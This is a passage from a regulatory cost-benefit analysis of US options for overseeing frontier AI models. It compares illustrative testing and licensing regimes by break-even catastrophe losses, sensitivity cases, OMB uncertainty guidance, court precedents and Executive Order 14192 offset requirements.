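This comparison of options A, C, D and E combines the formulas for benefit and delay. Every input is illustrative. The yearly chance of a catastrophe, *p*, is 1 percent. Developers release ten models a year, each adding $10 billion a year in surplus, so delaying each one by a day costs $274 million a year. The agency finishes its reviews on time. The costs of running the agency, complying with its rules and losing new entrants are added later.

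Developers wait 30 days under option C. Option D gives the agency up to 90 days, but some reviews will finish early or overlap with the developer's own tests, so 60 days is a reasonable guess at the actual delay. The earlier cost example, in which a licence added 60 days to option C's 30, assumed that every review took the full 90. Option E's training review adds another 30 days, again after some overlap.

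| Option | Dangerous models stopped (*s*) | Leakage (*r*) | Binding delay | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Baseline | 0 | – | 0 days | 0 | 0 |
| C. Testing with blocking power | 0.3 | 0.4 | 30 days | 0.0018 × *L* | $8.2 billion |
| D. Deployment licence | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 days | 0.0030 × *L* | $16.4 billion |
| E. Training and deployment licence | 0.5 | 0.2 | 90 days | 0.0040 × *L* | $24.7 billion |

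For option C, the benefit is 0.01 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) × *L*, or 0.0018 × *L*, where *L* is the loss from a catastrophe. The cost is $100 billion × 30 ÷ 365, or $8.2 billion. The other rows use the same method.

Dividing the extra cost of each step by its extra benefit gives the loss at which the step breaks even.

| Step | Extra benefit | Extra cost | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 0.0018 × *L* | $8.2 billion | $4.57 trillion |
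| C to D | 0.0012 × *L* | $8.2 billion | $6.85 trillion |
| D to E | 0.0010 × *L* | $8.2 billion | $8.22 trillion |

Each step adds 30 days and so costs the same, but adds less protection than the step before. The best option therefore depends on the size of the catastrophe. The next table shows each option's net benefit over option A, in billions of dollars a year.

| Loss from a catastrophe | C | D | E | Best option |
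|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | −6.4 | −13.4 | −20.7 | A |
| $6 trillion | 2.6 | 1.6 | −0.7 | C |
| $7.5 trillion | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.3 | D |
| $10 trillion | 9.8 | 13.6 | 15.3 | E |

The second row is the one most likely to mislead an agency. At $10 million per death, a $6 trillion loss corresponds to 600,000 American deaths. The deployment licence (option D) prevents $18 billion of expected harm a year and costs $16.4 billion, so it beats doing nothing by $1.6 billion. An agency that compared it only with doing nothing would adopt it. But option C beats doing nothing by $2.6 billion. Moving from C to D prevents another $7.2 billion of harm and costs another $8.2 billion, which leaves the public $1 billion a year worse off. The licence looks worthwhile only because it includes the protection that option C would have provided more cheaply. On these inputs, the licence is better than doing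 nothing but worse than option C at any loss between about $5.5 trillion and $6.85 trillion.

The thresholds depend only on the expected yearly loss, *p* × *L*. Option C's benefits cover its costs once that loss reaches $46 billion, the deployment licence beats C from $68 billion, and the training licence beats the deployment licence from $82 billion. Someone who thinks a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 5 percent yearly chance should choose C, because the expected loss is $50 billion. At 10 percent the expected loss is $100 billion, and they should choose E, the training licence.

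Disclosure, option B, does not fit these formulas because it delays no releases and stops no models. It helps only if publishing test results makes developers more careful or lets outsiders notice a danger. If it cost $50 million a year and *L* were $6 trillion, it would break even by reducing the expected loss by about one part in 1,200. That reduction is small, but state laws already require much of the same disclosure, so a federal rule might still not achieve it. Because B costs and prevents so little, moving from B to C looks almost the same as moving from A to C.

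### Which changes reverse the ranking

The table below keeps *L* at $6 trillion and changes one part of the comparison at a time. The figures are again net benefits over option A, in billions of dollars a year.

| Change | C | D | E | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1.6 | −0.7 | C |
| AI's value grows by $67 billion a year, not $100 billion | 5.3 | 7.0 | 7.5 | E |
| Developers already accept 30 days of voluntary review | 10.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 | C |
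| Officials informally impose 60 days under A and C | 10.8 | 18.0 | 15.8 | D |
| Small agency, with an average licence review of half a year | −6.6 | −32.0 | −34.2 | A |
| Well-funded agency, with an average licence review of 36.5 days | −2.2 | 8.0 | 5.8 | D |
| Leakage of 75 percent (55 percent under E) | −3.7 | −8.9 | −11.2 | A |
| Better tests | 11.6 | 5.2 | 4.1 | C |
| Loss ten years away, at 3 percent | −0.2 | −3.0 | −6.8 | A |
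| Loss ten years away, at 7 percent | −2.7 | −7.3 | −12.5 | A |
| Agency, compliance and entry costs | 1.7 | −0.3 | −2.5 | C |
| Licence wrongly refuses one sound model in ten | 2.6 | −3.4 | −5.7 | C |

The ranking of the options depends on the assumed value of new models. With the $67 billion from the consumer surveys, which leave out businesses, delay costs a third less and the strictest option ranks first.

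If developers already give the government 30 days for voluntary review, option C adds no delay. The difference between C and D does not change, because each adds 30 fewer days of delay. But the range of losses where the licence beats doing nothing and still loses to option C widens, and now runs from $2.7 trillion to $6.85 trillion. If the voluntary review already stops 10 percent of dangerous models, the net benefits of C, D and E each fall by $3.6 billion, so their order stays the same.

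The licence does better if officials would informally keep developers waiting for 60 days whatever the law says. It then adds no delay compared with option C, and it is the better option however small the catastrophe is. This result assumes that the informal process does not already stop the models with ambiguous test results, because a licence would add little if it did.

Funding can reverse the ranking in either direction. An agency that can complete 12 reviews a year and receives ten applications takes half a year on average to decide each one, so under a licence the delay costs $50 billion a year. Under option C, about 85 percent of the same agency's reviews would still be unfinished after 30 days, and the share of dangerous models stopped would fall from 30 percent to less than 5 percent. If the agency can complete 20 reviews a year, the average licence decision takes 36.5 days, but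 44 percent of option C's reviews still miss the 30-day limit. The licence then comes out about $10 billion ahead of option C. Much of that advantage would disappear if Congress let the agency extend late reviews under option C, as Khan suggests.

Leakage of 75 percent represents a case in which foreign or open models catch up within six months. At that rate, option C breaks even at a loss of $11 trillion, and the step from C to D breaks even at $16.4 trillion. The figure for option E assumes that its security rules still reduce leakage by 20 percentage points. That may be optimistic, because attackers with an equivalent foreign model have less reason to steal an American one.

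Better tests help option C most. With only 5 ambiguous cases in 100, as in the earlier example, option C would stop 55 dangerous models and a licence would stop at most 60. The licence would then have to prevent a catastrophe costing $27 trillion to justify its extra 30 days.

If this year's models caused the catastrophe ten years from now, a $6 trillion loss would be worth $4.46 trillion today at a 3 percent discount rate and $3.05 trillion at 7 percent. Option C would narrowly fail at the lower rate and clearly fail at the higher one. LawAI asked OMB in 2023 to consider a zero rate for irreversible harms, which would have restored option C's $2.6 billion. The 2003 Circular allows an extra calculation at a lower rate, but only for effects on later generations. If the danger instead came from models that nobody will build for ten years, the agency could postpone both the licence and its costs.

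The row for other costs includes $100 million for the agency and $750 million for compliance under options C, D and E, plus $1 billion for lost entry under D and E. These costs are enough to make the deployment licence worse than doing nothing.

Wrongful refusals cost more. If the agency refuses one sound model a year and the model arrives six months late, the public loses $5 billion. This cost is hard to avoid under a licence because some models with unclear results are sound. Including it, the step from C to D breaks even only at a loss of $11 trillion.

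### What the Circular requires when the numbers are uncertain

Circular A-4 requires a formal uncertainty analysis for rules above $1 billion a year. For a rule this large, the analysis must estimate how likely the different outcomes are, and changing one input at a time is not enough. When OMB announced the draft in 2003, it aimed this requirement at rules based on uncertain science.

An analyst usually gives each input a range, has a computer draw thousands of combinations at random, and reports how often each option performs best. If nobody can defend any probabilities, the Circular allows a set of scenarios without them.

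An option can have the largest average net benefit without being the best choice in any of the cases averaged. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that frontier AI is fairly safe, with *p* at about 0.17 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it is very dangerous, with *p* at 8.5 percent. The average is still 1 percent, so at a loss of $6 trillion option C still has the largest average net benefit, $2.6 billion a year. But C isn't the best choice in either case. If AI is fairly safe, C loses $6.4 billion a year and the government should do nothing. If AI is very dangerous, C gains $84 billion a year, but option E gains $179 billion.

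An agency that knew which case it faced would gain $17.9 billion a year on average instead of $2.6 billion. Finding out would therefore be worth up to about $15 billion a year, many times the cost of any AI testing centre. No research could fully settle the question, but the value of finding out is a good argument for writing a rule that tightens automatically if tests or incidents reveal more danger.

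OMB's guidance gives little help in choosing the probabilities. Legal Planet's *cost benefit analysis and deep uncertainty* (2022) says its treatment of catastrophes whose likelihood nobody can confidently quantify is vague and may have been out of date even in 2003. The short-lived revision was not much better on this point. LawAI complained that the 2023 draft dealt with uncertainty between competing models largely in a footnote.

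### Other common errors

Some analyses wrongly credit the licence with preventing the whole catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of $6 trillion, the expected loss is $60 billion a year. The deployment licence prevents $18 billion of that, which is $7.2 billion more than option C prevents. The error is present if the estimated benefit equals the probability of the catastrophe times the loss, with no allowance for missed dangers or leakage.

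Assuming a perfect review is a milder version of the same mistake. If the agency caught every dangerous model, the licence would prevent $36 billion of harm a year, twice the figure above. An analyst has made this mistake if the estimated benefit is the same whether the agency's budget is $20 million or $100 million. The analyst often underestimates the delay as well, by assuming that every review ends by the statutory deadline.

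An analyst can also overlook what developers do after being refused a license. They may fix the model and reapply, use it internally, release it abroad or give up. An analyst who leaves out these responses has probably counted all the harm from dangerous models as prevented. They have also misstated the cost of refusing sound models by treating it as either zero or the model's entire value, when the usual loss may be a delay of some months.

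Finally, an analyst may treat a benefit that nobody can measure as if it were zero or infinite. An analyst who treats it as zero lists $16.4 billion in costs in the summary table, marks the benefits "not quantified" and reports a net loss of $16.4 billion. Treating it as infinite leads the analyst to call the benefits incalculable and conclude that they outweigh the costs. That reasoning would justify option E, or a complete ban, just as well as option D. Calculating a break-even figure for each step avoids both mistakes.

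### How OIRA and the courts would judge the analysis

A weak analysis alone would probably not stop a frontier AI rule. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6 percent of the rules under review and that OIRA returned fewer than 1 percent. Some of those withdrawals had political or other causes. The economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock concluded in 2008 that economic analysis had little effect on agencies' decisions. Agencies often write the analysis after they have chosen the rule, and it may be only a few pages long.

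OIRA has the most influence over narrow, technical rules whose analysis clearly supports a stricter or weaker standard. A frontier licence is not that kind of rule, because the most important inputs to its analysis are guesses. OIRA's staff would probably question the agency about the source of *p*, the choice of baseline and the step from C to D. They might ask for a shorter review or a narrower definition of covered models.

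The president's wishes would matter more. A White House that wanted a licence would be unlikely to abandon it over a net loss of $1 billion calculated from illustrative numbers. The current administration, whose June order disclaims mandatory licensing, could cite the same figure as a reason to send the rule back.

OIRA review is also one-sided because it covers the rules agencies propose but not their decisions to propose nothing, as Livermore (2022) points out in *Catastrophic Risk Review*. This does little harm where active agencies already regulate a danger, but catastrophes are more likely to result from government inaction. If no agency proposes a rule for frontier AI, nobody has to calculate what option A costs the public. Livermore wants OIRA to lead a regular search for catastrophic risks that agencies could reduce at a reasonable cost. The "prompt letters" that OIRA sent under President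 George W. Bush are a precedent, since some of them urged agencies to deal with neglected risks.

Opponents would almost certainly challenge a licensing rule in court, as they do most major rules. About 30 percent of challenged rules fail, usually for procedural or legal reasons rather than because of their economics. Executive Order 12866 gives nobody a right to sue over a bad analysis, but the analysis becomes part of the record judges read when deciding whether a rule is "arbitrary or capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. Judges generally want a reason for each important choice but do not insist that the choice be the best one.

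In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule on corporate elections, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission had weighed its costs and benefits inconsistently. In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), the same court upheld a rule meant partly to help prevent financial crises, although the agency had put no dollar value on that benefit. Cass Sunstein, another former head of OIRA, has suggested that even a $600 million rule against financial crises could be upheld without a dollar value on that benefit. An AI agency could make a similar argument about preventing catastrophes if it explained why the benefit was so hard to measure.

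Leaving out option C would be riskier. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the government for repealing a car safety rule without considering an obvious alternative, requiring airbags. An AI agency that compared a licence only with doing nothing could face the same objection. If it analysed option C and gave a sensible reason for going further, such as the risk that its own reviews would be late, a court would probably accept the choice unless the statute required the option with the largest net benefit.

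In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The ruling mainly affects whether the agency has the power to require a licence, but a sceptical judge might also examine the agency's numbers more closely.

### Offsetting cuts under Executive Order 14192

A rule that passes the cost-benefit test can still violate Executive Order 14192, the 2025 order that restored the old Circular. For each new rule, an agency must identify ten existing ones to repeal, and the savings must cover the new rule's costs. Under the order, OMB's director also sets a yearly limit on the total cost of each agency's rules (Federal Register, 2025). The limit can be negative, which forces the agency to cut costs overall.

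Benefits do not count towards the offset. A licence that prevented $18 billion of harm a year would need the same cuts as an equally expensive one that prevented none. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) makes clear that the agency must still weigh costs against benefits under the older order. The licence therefore has to pass two tests, and the offset test favours whichever option costs least.

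The cuts would have to be enormous. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* normally treats a rule's yearly cost as permanent and converts it into a present value at 7 percent, so $200 million a year becomes $2.9 billion. Later costs count for less, because the accounts use 2024 as their base year. If the deployment licence began in 2027 and cost $16.4 billion a year, the calculation would be

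$16.4 billion ÷ 1.07³ ÷ 0.07 = about $192 billion.

Option C would need about $96 billion in savings, and a disclosure rule costing $50 million a year would need less than $600 million. These figures assume that OIRA counts the value users lose through delay as a cost. It probably would, because the guidance follows the Circular's concept of opportunity cost. Congress could reduce the burden by making the licence temporary. If the deployment licence expired after five years and OIRA accepted the shorter period, the licence would need about $55 billion in savings.

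OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* puts government-wide savings at $211.8 billion, from 646 deregulatory actions against five significant new regulatory ones. OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* also uses present values as of 2024, so the figures are comparable, and the licence's cost would have offset about nine-tenths of the savings. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* argues that the results are much less impressive than they look, so the true savings may be smaller. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*, reports that the administration's plan for 2026 covers 702 rules and projects $1.5 trillion in savings.

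A new AI commission would have no old rules to repeal. The Commerce Department could use savings from any of its offices, including savings left over from earlier years, but it may not have enough. CEI's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) counts only three Commerce rules among the 345 economically significant rules on the government's agenda. Either agency could ask OMB's director to transfer savings from another part of the government.

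The order exempts national security rules, but Clark's guidance makes that exemption narrow. The analysis must show that the rule's main direct benefit is better national or homeland security. For a binding rule, OIRA and the agency must also agree that there is "good cause" to skip the usual public comment, for instance because delay would be dangerous. An agency would find that hard to argue for a permanent licensing system that took it a year or more to design, even if the licence is aimed at hacking and biological weapons.

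Other exemptions mostly delay the cuts. An agency may issue an emergency rule, or one with an imminent deadline set by Congress, before it finds the cuts, but it generally has to find them later. New licence fees are transfers, so they need no offset if they impose no net cost. The director can also exempt a particular rule, and must do so if the president's chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy asks.

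Exemptions are common. Of the 64 economically significant actions that CEI lists as recently completed, 25 were deregulatory, 12 were regulatory, and 27 were exempt, outside the order or in a miscellaneous category. Most of those 27 concerned spending programmes and similar government functions, so they are a weak precedent for exempting a costly new duty on private companies. Congress could avoid the problem by exempting the licence in the statute that creates it.
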